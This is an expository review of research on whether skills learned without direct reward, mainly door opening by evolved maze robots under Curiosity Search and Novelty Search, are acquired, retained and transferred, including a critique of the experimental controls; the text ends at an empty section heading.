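# Whether skills learned without direct reward persist and transfer

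## Unrewarded skills, and how keeping and reusing them is tested

Researchers train artificial agents, such as simulated robots and game-playing programs, by scoring what they do. An agent often also learns skills that the score doesn't directly reward. For example, a program that earns points only for reaching new places may learn to climb ladders on the way. Whether the agent really has such a skill, whether the skill lasts once nothing depends on it, and whether it helps with a later task are separate questions, and an experiment can answer one without answering the others. These questions matter partly because nobody can list in advance everything a long-lived agent will have to do. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that an agent that learns only what is currently rewarded may no longer have access to the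 experience it needs by the time its task changes.

### A robot, some floor and a door

A small wheeled robot moves through a simulated maze whose floor is divided into a grid of tiles. It earns one point for each tile it touches for the first time. Coloured doors close off some of the corridors. To open a red door, the robot has to come close to it and switch on one particular output of its controller; a blue door responds to a different output. Opening a door earns no points, but the tiles behind it do, and a robot that never opens a door soon has no new tiles to reach.

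Stanton and Clune (2016), in *Curiosity Search*, built five mazes of this kind to study evolved robots that get credit for doing things they haven't done before in their lifetime. Most of their robots evolved under the score *f = t + d*, where *t* is the number of different tiles a robot touches and *d* is the number of doors it opens. A control group evolved under *f = t*.

The score *t + d* includes a *direct reward* for door opening, a term that gives points for performing the skill itself. Under *f = t* the reward is *indirect*, because the robot earns points for something it can reach only by using the skill. One score can easily combine both. In *t + d*, opening a door adds one point, the same as a single tile, so a robot that opens a door onto a long corridor still earns most of its extra points from the corridor.

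A skill can also be a *by-product*, neither rewarded nor needed. Suppose a bell on the maze wall rings when something brushes against it. A robot that navigates by keeping against the wall will ring the bell on every lap. The ringing adds nothing to the score, and the robot could cover the same floor without ringing the bell.

In the remaining case there is *no reward at all*. If the robot roams with the score switched off while its controller trains only to predict the next sensor reading from the last action, the controller may still learn that the red output makes red doors disappear. This differs from training on a *curiosity reward*, which an agent generates for itself, for example whenever its predictions turn out wrong. Such an agent does collect a reward, and if opening doors leads to surprising rooms, it is rewarded indirectly for opening them.

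Each of these labels describes how one skill relates to one score, so several can apply within a single experiment. Meinert and colleagues treat what they call reward-independent learning the same way. The agent may be earning reward for other things at the time, as long as the signal it learns from does not depend on the reward that later makes the skill useful.

### How evolution produces a skill that nobody scored

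A robot's controller is usually a neural network, a set of simple units joined by links. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit drives the next. The network turns sensor readings into motor commands, so its weights determine what the robot does in a given situation. *The Basics*, a chapter of a textbook on evolving neural networks, describes how an evolutionary algorithm searches for good weights. The algorithm keeps a *population* of candidates, each with a *genome*, which here is a list of weights that usually starts as random numbers. A *fitness function* scores each candidate's performance in a trial as a single number, and candidates with higher fitness are more likely to become parents. Their offspring inherit the genome with small random changes, or *mutations*, and often with stretches from a second parent mixed in. The offspring form the next *generation*,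 and the process repeats. Stanton and Clune evolved a population of 125 robots for 2,000 generations and ran each experiment 25 times.

Suppose that most robots touch 40 tiles and then circle in front of a red door. In one offspring, a mutation strengthens the link from the red-door sensor to the red-door output. The door opens, the robot touches 30 more tiles behind it, and it scores 70 under *f = t*. It will probably become a parent, and many of its descendants will open red doors too. The algorithm compares only the scores and doesn't record whether a robot opened a door. If every robot got the same score, selection would be random, and the door-opening mutation would spread or vanish by chance.

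So evolution may have selected for door opening even though doors don't appear in the formula. According to Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. His example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Every animal with a heart does both, so both traits spread together, but there was selection only for pumping, because only pumping causes the animals to leave more offspring.

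Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini had argued that where two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which of them selection favoured. Sober replied that the difference is an ordinary causal one, which experiments can reveal. An experimenter could stop a heart from pumping but let it thump, or muffle it and let it pump, and see which change lowers fitness. The same test is much easier in a maze simulator. Under *f = t*, the robot's score falls if its door outputs are disconnected but stays the same if the bell is removed, so there is selection for door opening and none for ringing. By-products can also have a genetic source. When one gene has two effects (*pleiotropy*), selection for the useful effect can spread the other one too, even if it is mildly harmful.

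This distinction determines how to interpret an experiment on whether skills last. If robots still open doors after another thousand generations under *f = t*, their skill has not survived a period without reward, because opening doors still gave them access to more floor, which raised their fitness.

### How reinforcement learning produces one

In reinforcement learning an agent changes in the course of its own training. Its *policy*, again usually a neural network, takes in what the agent observes and gives out an action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment sends back a new observation and a *reward*, a number that may be zero at most steps. A learning rule then adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more probable. In REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, the adjustment after an action has this form:

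θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, R for the reward that the agent collects afterwards, and α for a small step size. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more likely, and R scales that change. When R is zero, the action doesn't change the weights. An unrewarded skill can still degrade, because the agent's other actions do earn reward and their updates change weights that the skill may also use.

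Indirect reward creates a difficulty for reinforcement learning that evolution doesn't have. According to *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, another chapter of the same textbook, evolution uses the total reward at the end of a trial, whereas reinforcement learning uses the reward at every step. When the robot opens a door, it earns nothing at that step. It earns points later, as it drives across the new tiles, and the learning rule has to credit those points to opening the door and not to the left turn just before it. *The Basics* describes this problem of credit assignment as still hard when rewards are sparse. If a learner fails to pick up a skill under indirect reward, its learning rule may therefore be at fault, and the same score might work well for evolution.

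### Two meanings of remembering

Evolved robots need not learn anything while they operate. Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017) write in *Born to Learn* that earlier research on evolving neural networks mostly used fixed weights and treated evolution as a substitute for learning. The field later turned to *plastic* networks, whose connections change with experience. Stanton and Clune's robots have fixed weights, so they have all their skills from their first moment in the maze. Their networks are also feedforward, meaning that signals run from sensors to motors without loops. A robot's response therefore depends only on its present sensor readings, and its network keeps no trace of what the robot did earlier.

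Such a robot "remembers" how to open a red door only in the sense that its inherited weights still produce the right output in front of one. Forgetting happens between generations, when mutations damage those weights and selection doesn't remove the damaged robots. An agent that learns during its lifetime can lose a skill when later training changes the weights that carried it. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. Delays measured in generations and in training steps are therefore different, so to interpret a report that a skill lasted, readers need to know which kind of delay passed and what could change during it.

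### Acquisition, retention, savings and transfer

*Acquisition* means that the agent can do something after training that it could not do before. The amount of floor a robot covers is weak evidence of acquisition. Stanton and Clune imposed no penalty for a wrong output, and their robots could try again at every time step, so a robot that switched its door outputs haphazardly might get through some doors by luck. A stricter test isolates the skill by placing the robot within reach of one door, in a small space with nothing to navigate, and checking whether the door opens. Stanton and Clune built four such test mazes, one for each colour, and allowed 250 time steps in each. The robot must be tested in all four, because one whose red output was permanently on would pass the red test without being able to tell red from blue. The test also needs an untrained control, such as a robot with random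 weights, run under the same conditions, because only success beyond the control's rate counts as skill.

*Retention* is the ability to perform the skill after a period in which it earned no reward. A test of retention is informative only if the agent could have lost the skill during that period. If the experimenter freezes the weights, the robot will still open doors after any delay. Meinert and colleagues note more generally that an agent can appear stable simply because it has stopped updating. A proper test keeps training or evolution running under a score to which door opening contributes nothing, directly or indirectly, and then repeats the isolated test.

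An agent that fails at that stage may have lost the skill, or may still have it and not apply it. Meinert and colleagues describe an experiment by Kessler and others on tasks in which the same observation calls for incompatible actions under different objectives. Kessler's group stored the policy for each task in a separate output section of the network and used reward feedback to pick the right section at test time, which let them distinguish a lost policy from one the agent had failed to select. The timing of the test also matters, because performance on an old task can drop sharply just after training on a new one begins and then partly recover. A single measurement may therefore miss the low point or record only that.

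An agent that has truly lost the ability to open doors may still have kept something from its training, and we can measure this by counting how many practice runs it needs to relearn the skill. Suppose a robot needed 1,000 runs to master the red door the first time, fails the test after a long period without reward, and then masters the door again in 300. It has saved 700 runs, or 70 per cent of the original number. Memory researchers call this *savings*. A performance test alone would have given this robot the same zero as one that had to start from nothing.

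The robot is better compared with a second robot that has had the same training except for the doors, and now meets them for the first time, than with its own first attempt. Since that attempt, it has learned to steer and use its sensors, which would speed up any new lesson. Long training can also have the opposite effect, because a network may become less able to learn as earlier changes accumulate, which Meinert and colleagues discuss as *loss of plasticity*. In an evolving population, the same measurement is made in generations.

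*Transfer* is better performance, or faster learning, in a new setting because of what the agent learned earlier. To test for both, Stanton and Clune moved robots from one maze into four others and measured how much floor they covered before and after further evolution. A robot that has only memorized a route will do poorly in a new layout, but one that steers well will cover more ground in almost any maze, so the test does not isolate the door skill. Quick improvement in the new setting is not enough to show transfer either, since a capable learner may be learning the skill there for the first time. Meinert and colleagues therefore ask for a matched condition without the relevant earlier experience, and they warn that good transfer does not by itself show how the agent acquired what it transferred.

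### Incidental and targeted learning

*Targeted skill learning* is training in which the score or a chosen goal specifies a skill and rewards mastering it. *Incidental skill learning* is acquiring a skill that the training score does not specify, whether or not the score indirectly requires it. Robots that open doors under *t + d* are a mild case of targeted learning. Cases of incidental learning include robots that open doors under *t* alone, the wall-hugger that rings the bell, and the roaming robot that learns what its red output does.

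The distinction between incidental and targeted learning differs from the one between outside and self-generated reward. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, calls a motivation *extrinsic* when its function is to gain material resources or, for a robot, to accomplish its user's goals, and *intrinsic* when its function is to gain knowledge and skills. An intrinsically motivated agent can learn to open doors incidentally or as a target. If it gets a curiosity reward for views that it failed to predict, learning to open doors is incidental. If it sets itself the goal of opening the red door and rewards itself for getting better at it, the learning is targeted, even though there is no outside reward.

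Baldassarre also explains that the benefit of intrinsic motivation is hard to measure because the knowledge and skills it produces become useful only later, when an external task requires them. One remedy is to let the agent learn in one phase and test it in a second. In the REAL competition for robot learning, a simulated robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper first handles a set of objects freely, with no goal or reward. It then has to recreate particular arrangements of those objects, and its success measures what it learned in the first phase.

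Some experiments introduce rewards only after an agent has explored without them. This design can show that the agent learned something without reward, which psychologists call *latent learning* when the knowledge stays hidden until a later task requires it. The design depends heavily on its controls. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports an attempt to use it with language models that operate graphical interfaces. In one group of tasks, a model with 3 billion parameters gained 29.0 during unrewarded exploration, and one with 7 billion gained 2.0. On some benchmarks, the larger model did worse after unrewarded exploration than before any of this training. It also did worse after training with rewards throughout, so the lack of reward cannot be the whole explanation.

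The most direct test of retention is to reward a skill until the agent learns it, remove both the direct and indirect rewards, and continue training or evolution. Researchers can then measure how much of the skill is left by testing it in isolation and timing how long the agent takes to relearn it. Scoring floor alone, as in Stanton and Clune's control group, can show that indirect reward is enough for an agent to acquire a skill. It can't show whether the skill would last without reward, because the floor score keeps rewarding it indirectly. Training on curiosity alone shows which skills an agent learns without any outside reward. To find out how leaving a skill out of the score helps or hurts, researchers have to compare incidental with targeted learning, giving both groups the same amount of experience and the same final test.

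## Evolved robots that learn to open doors when only exploration is scored

Stanton and Clune built their door mazes to test whether evolution could produce generalists. Evolutionary algorithms tend to produce specialists, each suited to one task. By their definition, a generalist is a single robot with all or most of the skills its environment requires, and the coloured doors represent those skills. Whether robots would learn to open doors without earning points for it was a side question, which they answered with a control experiment in the supplementary material. What can be concluded from that control depends on details of the mazes, the sensors and the scoring.

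### The mazes and the robots

The five mazes are called Cross, Finger, Hard, S and Tri. Each has one starting point, no goal, and doors in up to four colours (red, blue, green and yellow). Closed doors block the robot, but once opened they stay open for the rest of the trial. A trial lasts 2,500 time steps in the Cross Maze and 5,000 in the other four, which have more floor space. To cover a whole maze, a robot has to come back through the starting point at least once.

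The robot gets 36 sensor readings. Six range-finders measure the distance to the walls. Six tile sensors each cover one slice of the surroundings and count the unvisited tiles in it. For each door colour, six more sensors read 1 if their slice contains an unopened door of that colour and 0 otherwise. The tile and door sensors work at any distance but not through walls or closed doors.

Stanton and Clune call the tile sensors an *intra-life novelty compass* because they point to places where the robot has not yet been. The simulator records which tiles the robot has visited and feeds it that record, so a robot without any memory can avoid going over the same floor again. Stanton and Clune describe the compass as optional, but the basic network they used in all their experiments included it.

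The readings pass through a hidden layer to six outputs, two for the motors and one for each door colour. *Deep Curiosity Search* (Stanton and Clune, 2018), which applies the method to Atari games, puts the size of these earlier networks at about 100 parameters, compared with millions in the networks that play such games.

### What it takes to open a red door

The robot must first come within range, which means within twice the door's width of its centre. At every time step the simulator then takes the four door outputs, *n*, and applies a *softmax*, a function that turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. For red it gives

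p(red) = e^n(red) / (e^n(red) + e^n(blue) + e^n(green) + e^n(yellow))

and the other colours have the same denominator. A red door opens if p(red) is at least twice as large as each of the other three values. When we divide p(red) by p(blue), the denominators cancel and leave e^(n(red) − n(blue)). This ratio reaches 2 when the raw red output exceeds the raw blue output by ln 2, or about 0.69. The same lead is necessary over green and yellow.

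Suppose the red output is 0.9 and the others are 0.2. The lead is 0.7, the ratio is 2.01, and the door opens. If the yellow output rises to 0.3, the lead over yellow falls to 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.82, and the door stays shut. If the outputs run from 0 to 1, as with standard sigmoid units, the required lead of 0.69 is most of the range, so the network has to drive the red output high while holding the other three low. Stanton and Clune also tried a stricter rule that required every other output to be zero. The robots took longer to evolve, but the results were otherwise the same.

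To open a red door, a robot therefore needs links that carry a signal from the red-door sensors to the red output and are strong enough to give it that lead. The robot doesn't need to time the signal, because the sensors respond from far away. The red output can already be on as the robot approaches, and the door opens when the robot comes into range. The tile sensors then detect the floor behind the door, and a robot that already steers towards unvisited tiles will drive through.

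A robot whose red output is always high can still open red doors, but none of its other outputs can be 0.69 higher than the rest. To open doors of a second colour, its outputs have to change with its door sensor readings.

### Why a search for novelty should produce specialists

The main competing method in the experiment was Novelty Search, which ignores the goal and rewards robots for behaving differently from others. Lehman and Stanley (2011) proposed it in *Abandoning Objectives* to address *deception*, where rewarding progress toward a goal can lead evolution into a dead end. In a maze, for example, the robots that stop nearest to the goal may be stuck behind a wall, while those on the right path score badly because they are still far away.

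To measure this, Lehman and Stanley reduced each robot's behaviour to the place where it ended its trial. The novelty of a robot *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · (dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ))

The neighbours μ come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were highly novel when they appeared. The archive stops the search from returning to places it has already covered. In a maze with deceptive dead ends, Novelty Search produced a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. Evolution that rewarded closeness to the goal did so in 3 of 40 runs, and random selection in 4.

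The same study contains an example of incidental learning. Robots earned nothing for steering around walls, but in a closed maze they had to do it to end up somewhere new. Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could be novel by wandering into empty space in slightly different directions. Novelty Search now reached the goal in only 5 of 100 runs. The scoring rule was the same in both mazes, but in the open one robots could score well without navigating.

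Stanton and Clune expected Novelty Search to produce specialists when different places require different skills. Suppose each branch of a cross-shaped maze has doors of its own colour, with red doors in the west branch. The first robots to open red doors reproduce because they end up far along that branch, where no robot has been. Once many robots have ended up there, the novel places are in other branches, and robots that open doors of other colours do better. A robot that explored the west branch and then went east would gain nothing over one that went straight east, because only its final position counts. The population would learn to open doors of every colour without any single robot needing to open more than one or two colours.

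A second version of Novelty Search compares whole trajectories, so it gives a robot credit for an unusual route, including one through several branches. Lehman and Stanley had already shown that their method could handle such long descriptions, since it solved the same maze about as quickly when they recorded 200 positions per robot. Stanton and Clune expected this version to produce some generalists, but noted that a robot can also have an unusual trajectory by doing very little.

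### Curiosity Search and the other treatments

Curiosity Search counts a tile as new if the robot has not touched it since its trial began, even if every other robot in the population has. The score is *f = t + d*, where *t* is the number of new tiles touched and *d* is the number of doors opened. A robot that already opens red doors keeps earning those points and can add to them only by going somewhere else as well. Door colour does not affect the score, so three red doors earn three points, the same as one red, one blue and one green. Two robots with quite different abilities can therefore have the same score, which Stanton and Clune thought might help to keep the population varied.

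A new algorithm, *Target Endpoints*, serves as a lower bound because it should produce extreme specialists. For each tile in the maze, it keeps the robot that finished closest to that tile. A robot gets no credit for anything it did on the way and does best by driving to one place and stopping there.

The last treatment combined Curiosity Search and Novelty Search as two separate objectives, so that evolution could favour robots that explore widely and differ from each other. Stanton and Clune ran this combination and Target Endpoints in one software package, and Curiosity Search alone and Novelty Search alone in another. Both packages used the same simulator and the same network inputs and outputs, and Stanton and Clune report that they gave similar results, but comparisons between packages are slightly less well controlled than comparisons within one.

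### How much of the mazes the robots explored

Stanton and Clune examined more than 500 randomly chosen trajectories and found the specialists they had expected. Under the end-position version of Novelty Search, the population as a whole went everywhere, but a typical robot explored one branch. Even the best explorers covered less than half of the floor in four of the five mazes. Scoring whole trajectories increased coverage significantly.

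In the Cross Maze, Target Endpoints and the end-position version both produced robots that covered just under 40 per cent of the floor. Curiosity Search did significantly better than the trajectory version (p < 0.0001), and the combination covered almost 90 per cent, about 15 to 25 per cent more than either of its parts. A robot that covered that much floor almost certainly opened doors in several branches.

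Across the five mazes, the combination covered between 75 and 98 per cent and beat every other treatment. Target Endpoints never exceeded 50 per cent. Curiosity Search alone had a smaller advantage. It outperformed trajectory-based Novelty Search when Stanton and Clune pooled the five mazes (p < 0.001), but the difference was not significant in some mazes, such as the Finger Maze.

These numbers measure how much floor the robots covered. Stanton and Clune treat exploration and skill as interchangeable in their mazes because a robot can't get far without opening doors, but they warn that this won't hold everywhere. For example, a robot might learn many gaits without ever leaving the room. Floor covered is a reasonable proxy for skill when comparing whole algorithms, but it becomes a problem when looking for a small difference in door opening.

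### The tiles-only control

For the control, Stanton and Clune removed *d* from the formula and evolved robots under *f = t*, using Curiosity Search both alone and combined with Novelty Search. They found no significant difference between these robots and those evolved under *t + d*, either in any maze or in the pooled results. They concluded that "it is enough for the algorithm to reward exploration alone".

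It is not surprising that the door term mattered little. If a robot that has touched 40 tiles opens a door and has time to cover the 12 tiles behind it, its score rises from 40 to 53 under *t + d* and to 52 under *t*. Under either formula, it easily outscores its relatives that stay outside. The direct reward accounts for one of the 13 points gained under *t + d*, or about 8 per cent.

The two formulas rank robots differently only in special cases. Suppose a mutation lets a robot open the door, but the robot then turns away. It scores 41 under *t + d*, a small advantage over its relatives, but 40 under *t*, which gives it no advantage. The door term could therefore help evolution keep door opening until robots also evolve to go through. Such help was probably little needed in these mazes, because opening a door exposes unvisited tiles to the compass, and a robot that already follows the compass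 will usually go through. Without the compass, the tiles-only robots might have done worse, but Stanton and Clune don't report a run that tests this.

The control removed the point for opening each door but still scored the floor behind it, so it is evidence that robots learn to open doors under indirect reward. A stricter test would use doors with no floor behind them, or doors whose far side the robot could reach just as easily by another route. Opening one of these would earn one point under *t + d* and nothing under *t*. If robots evolved under *t* alone still learned to open doors of a colour that appeared only in such places, they would have acquired a skill with neither direct nor indirect reward.

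Stanton and Clune's outcome measure also limits what the control can show. They scored both groups on tiles plus doors, to make comparison with their other results easier, and did not report doors separately. If the tiles-only robots had missed an occasional door with little floor behind it, the total would barely have changed. Reporting how many doors of each colour each group opened would have answered the question directly.

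The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two groups were equal. Each experiment had 25 runs, and the comparison used a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group's runs tend to score higher than the other's. By a standard approximation, with 25 runs per group the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if a random run from the better group would beat a random run from the worse one about 73 per cent of the time. Pooling five mazes gives 125 runs per group and lowers that figure to about 60 per cent. The control therefore makes a large benefit from the door term unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. To show that the two scores work equally well, an experimenter would have to decide beforehand how small a difference is negligible, say 5 per cent of the floor, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within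 that margin.

### The mazes without doors

All this assumes that opening doors is a skill. Stanton and Clune considered whether a "dumb" robot might open doors by accident as it bounced around the maze.

They therefore repeated Curiosity Search and the trajectory version of Novelty Search in the same mazes with the doors removed. If doors took no skill to open, removing them should have made little difference, but in four of the mazes the robots explored nearly twice as much floor without doors (p < 0.0001). The gap between the two algorithms almost disappeared, and in the pooled results it was no longer significant. Stanton and Clune took this as evidence that opening each type of door is a distinct, non-trivial skill, and that Curiosity Search is better at acquiring these skills.

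The result shows that the doors were an obstacle, but it's weaker as evidence of skill. Closed doors block the tile sensors, so removing them also let the compass point to floor that had previously been hidden. Some of the extra exploration may have come from these better directions. The gap between the algorithms may also have vanished because robots that covered nearly twice as much floor were close to covering all of it, which left little room for either algorithm to beat the other.

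In the Cross Maze, removing the doors made no significant difference. Something else probably limited the robots there, perhaps the shorter trial. The Cross Maze is also where Curiosity Search had a clear lead over Novelty Search, and this control gives no reason to attribute that lead to the doors.

The control also can't show that opening doors of each of the four colours is a distinct skill. If robots had a single general ability to open doors, and it was hard to acquire, removing every door at once would have the same effect. The structure of the network provides a better argument that the skills are distinct. Each colour has its own sensors and its own output, and each pair has to be connected separately through evolution, so a mutation that connects the red sensors to the red output does nothing for blue. Stanton and Clune made this argument too, and tested the colours one at a time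 in small single-door mazes.

### Later evolutionary work on curiosity

Before these maze experiments, Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010) had already presented two fitness functions for evolved robots, called curiosity and discovery, in *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*. Unlike the door experiments, most later work compared how quickly different kinds of exploration find a goal. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), for instance, rewarded robots for deviating from the behaviour expected from earlier generations. In one maze, this method found the solution 67 times, against 48 for Novelty Search.

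The closest relative of Curiosity Search is Curiosity-ES, which Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search*, built from an evolutionary algorithm and a curiosity reward that other researchers had developed for reinforcement learning. A separate network learns to predict what an agent will observe next, given its present observation and its action. The error of that prediction at each step, added up over the trial, becomes part of the agent's fitness:

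curiosity fitness = Σ γ^(T−1−t) · (prediction error at step t)

*T* is the length of the trial, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much earlier steps count. With γ near 0, only the end of the trial matters, much as in Novelty Search on final positions. Le Tolguenec and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their mazes, so a surprise 100 steps before the end counted a little over a third as much as one at the end.

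This reward can fade over generations, which bears on whether skills last. The prediction network trains once per generation on experience from the whole population. If the maze had doors, opening one would be surprising at first, but once the network had learned from some robots what happens at a door, other robots would earn little for opening it. Curiosity Search, by contrast, rewards opening a door and reaching the floor behind it as much in the two-thousandth generation as in the first.

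Le Tolguenec and colleagues tested Curiosity-ES in three mazes and on three simulated control tasks: catching a ball in a cup, turning an object with a jointed finger, and stacking a box. It found solutions to all six. A reinforcement learner with the same type of curiosity reward solved only the ball task and one maze. They found that its prediction network learned faster than the agent explored, so the curiosity reward soon became too small to guide exploration.

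But in most of these runs, reaching the goal made up 80 per cent of the fitness. For one comparison on the control tasks, Le Tolguenec and colleagues set that share to zero, so that curiosity alone drove the search. Curiosity-ES still reached a wider range of final states than the other methods on two tasks, and about matched the best of them on the third. Its agents had learned to put objects into many different positions without any outside reward. However, a wide range across a population doesn't show that any single agent can produce a particular position on demand. The mazes had no doors, so they contained no separate skill that a score could include or leave out.

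More recent work has moved further from the original question. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "curiosity search" to name a whole class of methods, including intra-life novelty and some methods in which agents set their own goals. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), evolution searches for the best balance between curiosity and task reward at each stage of an agent's training, instead of producing the skills.

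Nobody seems to have published a study that repeated the tiles-only control, although one could easily go unnoticed in a supplement, as the original might have. The finding that evolved robots learn to open doors equally well without points for it therefore still rests on one set of mazes. The robots in those mazes had a compass, and opening a door was valuable almost entirely because it let them reach the floor behind it.

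## Whether the evolved robots keep the door skill and use it in new mazes

Because floor coverage depends on both door opening and steering, Stanton and Clune also tested door opening by itself in their four tiny single-door mazes. They used the best explorers from each treatment, without evolving them further. A robot's score is the fraction of the four doors it opens, with 250 time steps allowed for each.

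The Curiosity Search robots did slightly better than those from the trajectory version of Novelty Search. Stanton and Clune describe the differences between the medians as small, as they expected with so few possible scores. The advantage appeared in the interquartile range (the middle half of the scores) and was significant in three of the five groups of robots, grouped by the maze in which they evolved (p < 0.05). With all five groups pooled, both Curiosity Search and its combination with Novelty Search opened more doors than Novelty Search alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

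Stanton and Clune concluded that Curiosity Search robots "acquire and remember more door-opening skills". The test gives stronger evidence for acquiring than for remembering.

### What a robot with fixed weights can remember

These robots did not change between the end of evolution and the test, so they had no opportunity to forget anything.

The word "remember" makes more sense for a line of descent. Suppose a robot's ancestors could open red doors by generation 300, blue doors by generation 700 and green doors by generation 1,500. Mutations kept changing the weights throughout, and any of them could have broken the link between the red sensors and the red output. If a descendant in generation 2,000 still opens all three, its line has kept the red skill for 1,700 generations while adding the others. Stanton and Clune designed Curiosity Search to produce this kind of accumulation.

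But the red doors stayed in the maze throughout those generations, so this is retention of a skill that was still useful.

A low score is also hard to interpret. A line that never learned more than two colours ends at 0.5, and so does one that learned three and lost one. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to save ancestors at regular intervals and give them the same test. Stanton and Clune report results only for the robots from the end of evolution.

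### The robots that took the test

The Curiosity Search robots in the door test came from the main experiment, where the score was *t + d*. They had earned a point for every door they opened, while the Novelty Search and Target Endpoints robots had never earned anything for opening one. The difference between the groups could come from rewarding exploration within a lifetime, from the extra point per door, or from both.

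Door-test scores for the robots that evolved on tiles alone could have settled this, but Stanton and Clune report only how much those robots explored. They found that robots explore just as well without points for doors, and that Curiosity Search robots do better on the isolated door test. These findings come from different robots, so together they do not show that robots remember a skill nobody rewarded.

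The tiles-only robots would probably have done well on the isolated test, since they couldn't have explored so much without opening doors. But the test would have shown any colour they failed at.

The Novelty Search robots may be the better evidence for incidental learning. They evolved with no direct reward for doors, yet their median score was only slightly below that of robots directly rewarded for them. If their scores reflect real skill, indirect reward produced most of it. Whether they do depends on how an untrained robot would score, which Stanton and Clune don't report.

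The baseline might not be close to zero, because a robot whose red output is always on would score 0.25. A robot whose door outputs change with its distance from the walls might score higher, because the right output has 250 time steps in which to take the lead. Stanton and Clune tried penalizing wrong outputs during evolution, such as by freezing the robot or lowering its fitness, but every penalty severely reduced exploration. A stricter rule in the final test would not have this effect, because no evolution follows the test. The experimenter could count only the first door output to take a clear lead, and fail the robot if that output is for the wrong colour.

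In their later work on Atari games, Stanton and Clune described the maze result as improved acquisition of door-opening skills, which is the safer description.

### From the Cross Maze to the other four

Stanton and Clune ran the best explorers from the Cross Maze in the other four mazes to test whether the robots had learned something general or whether evolution had only tuned their reactions to the corridors of that one maze.

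Curiosity Search had a clear lead in the Cross Maze, but in new mazes, without further evolution, its robots explored about as much as robots from trajectory-based Novelty Search, with no significant difference in the pooled results. Robots evolved with both methods combined explored about 10 per cent more than those from any other treatment (p < 0.01, pooled).

Target Endpoints robots did unexpectedly well in the new mazes, where only the combination did better. They had explored the least in the Cross Maze, where they drove to one place and stopped. Stanton and Clune say they have no definitive explanation, but they suspect that these robots did well because most of them drive in remarkably straight lines and most of the new mazes have straight corridors near the start.

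If they are right, floor coverage in a new maze depends partly on whether a robot's driving habits happen to suit the layout, so it is a poor guide to door opening. In the isolated test, Curiosity Search robots had seemed better at opening doors than Target Endpoints robots, but the Target Endpoints robots explored more in the new mazes. The comparison isn't exact, because the door test used robots from all five mazes and the transfer experiment used only those from the Cross Maze.

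The door skill should carry over almost automatically, because a red door activates the same sensors and responds to the same output in every maze. It might not carry over if a robot relied on a cue other than colour. For example, the west branch of the Cross Maze has three red doors, so a robot might evolve to switch on its red output in response to the shape of that corridor. Stanton and Clune got similar results with other arrangements of colours, including a mixture in the west branch. This makes reliance on the corridor less likely, but they did not test it by moving robots from one arrangement to another.

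An experimenter could separate steering from door opening by running each robot in the new maze twice, once with the doors closed and once with them open. Suppose one robot covers 80 tiles with open doors and 40 with closed ones, while another covers 45 and 40. They perform equally with the doors closed, but the first steers well and is often stopped by doors, while the second steers badly and gets through most of the doors it meets. It would also help to record, for each door colour, the share of doors a robot opened among those it came within range of.

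Stanton and Clune then let robots from Curiosity Search and from trajectory-based Novelty Search evolve further in the new mazes, using Curiosity Search for both groups. The groups did not differ significantly, and any earlier gap disappeared as soon as this further evolution began. The combination and Target Endpoints could not be included in this part because of software incompatibilities.

Stanton and Clune took the result as a sign that the two groups were equally *evolvable*, meaning equally able to improve under selection. They don't report results for a population that started from random weights in the same mazes, so it isn't clear how much either group gained from evolving in the Cross Maze.

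### Better evidence that steering transfers

An earlier experiment had the controls that this one lacked. In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration* (2014), Velez and Clune used Novelty Search to evolve robots in a maze without doors, and took the first robot to reach the goal in each of 50 runs. They moved these robots to a maze with more than double the width and height, where walls would immediately stop a robot that repeated its old route.

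For comparison, Velez and Clune put 50 networks with random weights into the same maze. Evolved networks tend to grow larger, which might help by itself, so they added 50 more random networks, each with as many neurons as one of the evolved networks. Before any further evolution, the evolved robots covered significantly more of the new maze than either control group. This is good evidence that the evolved robots had learned a general ability to steer, although Novelty Search had rewarded them only for where they ended up.

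Velez and Clune also compared the Novelty Search robots with robots evolved under a score for getting closer to the goal. They needed 306 runs to get 50 of these robots that could solve the original maze, because most runs got stuck. In new mazes, these robots explored as well as those from Novelty Search. Both groups had evolved to steer around walls, although neither score directly rewarded it.

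The robots' earlier experience also sped up later evolution. Velez and Clune placed a goal at each of 14 locations in the new maze in turn and counted the evaluations until some robot reached it. Populations descended from the Novelty Search robots needed fewer evaluations than those descended from small random networks at all 14 locations, and the difference was significant at 10. Three of the other four locations were in the farthest parts of the maze, where the search took so long that the random networks had time to catch up.

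When the transferred robots began to evolve again under Novelty Search, the average distance they travelled from the start fell within five generations and then recovered. Velez and Clune explain that no robot had yet ended its run near the start of the new maze, so selection briefly favoured robots that stayed close, and the population lost some of its ability to travel far. Evolution can evidently reduce the use of a skill very quickly when selection acts against it. These data don't show how quickly a skill disappears when selection neither favours nor opposes it.

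The experiment had no doors, so it tested only steering. Velez and Clune did predict that a robot that learned to open doors and climb stairs in a house could probably use those skills in an office building. Stanton and Clune could easily have checked this by counting how many of the coloured doors from 2016 the transferred robots opened.

### Robots that change during their lives

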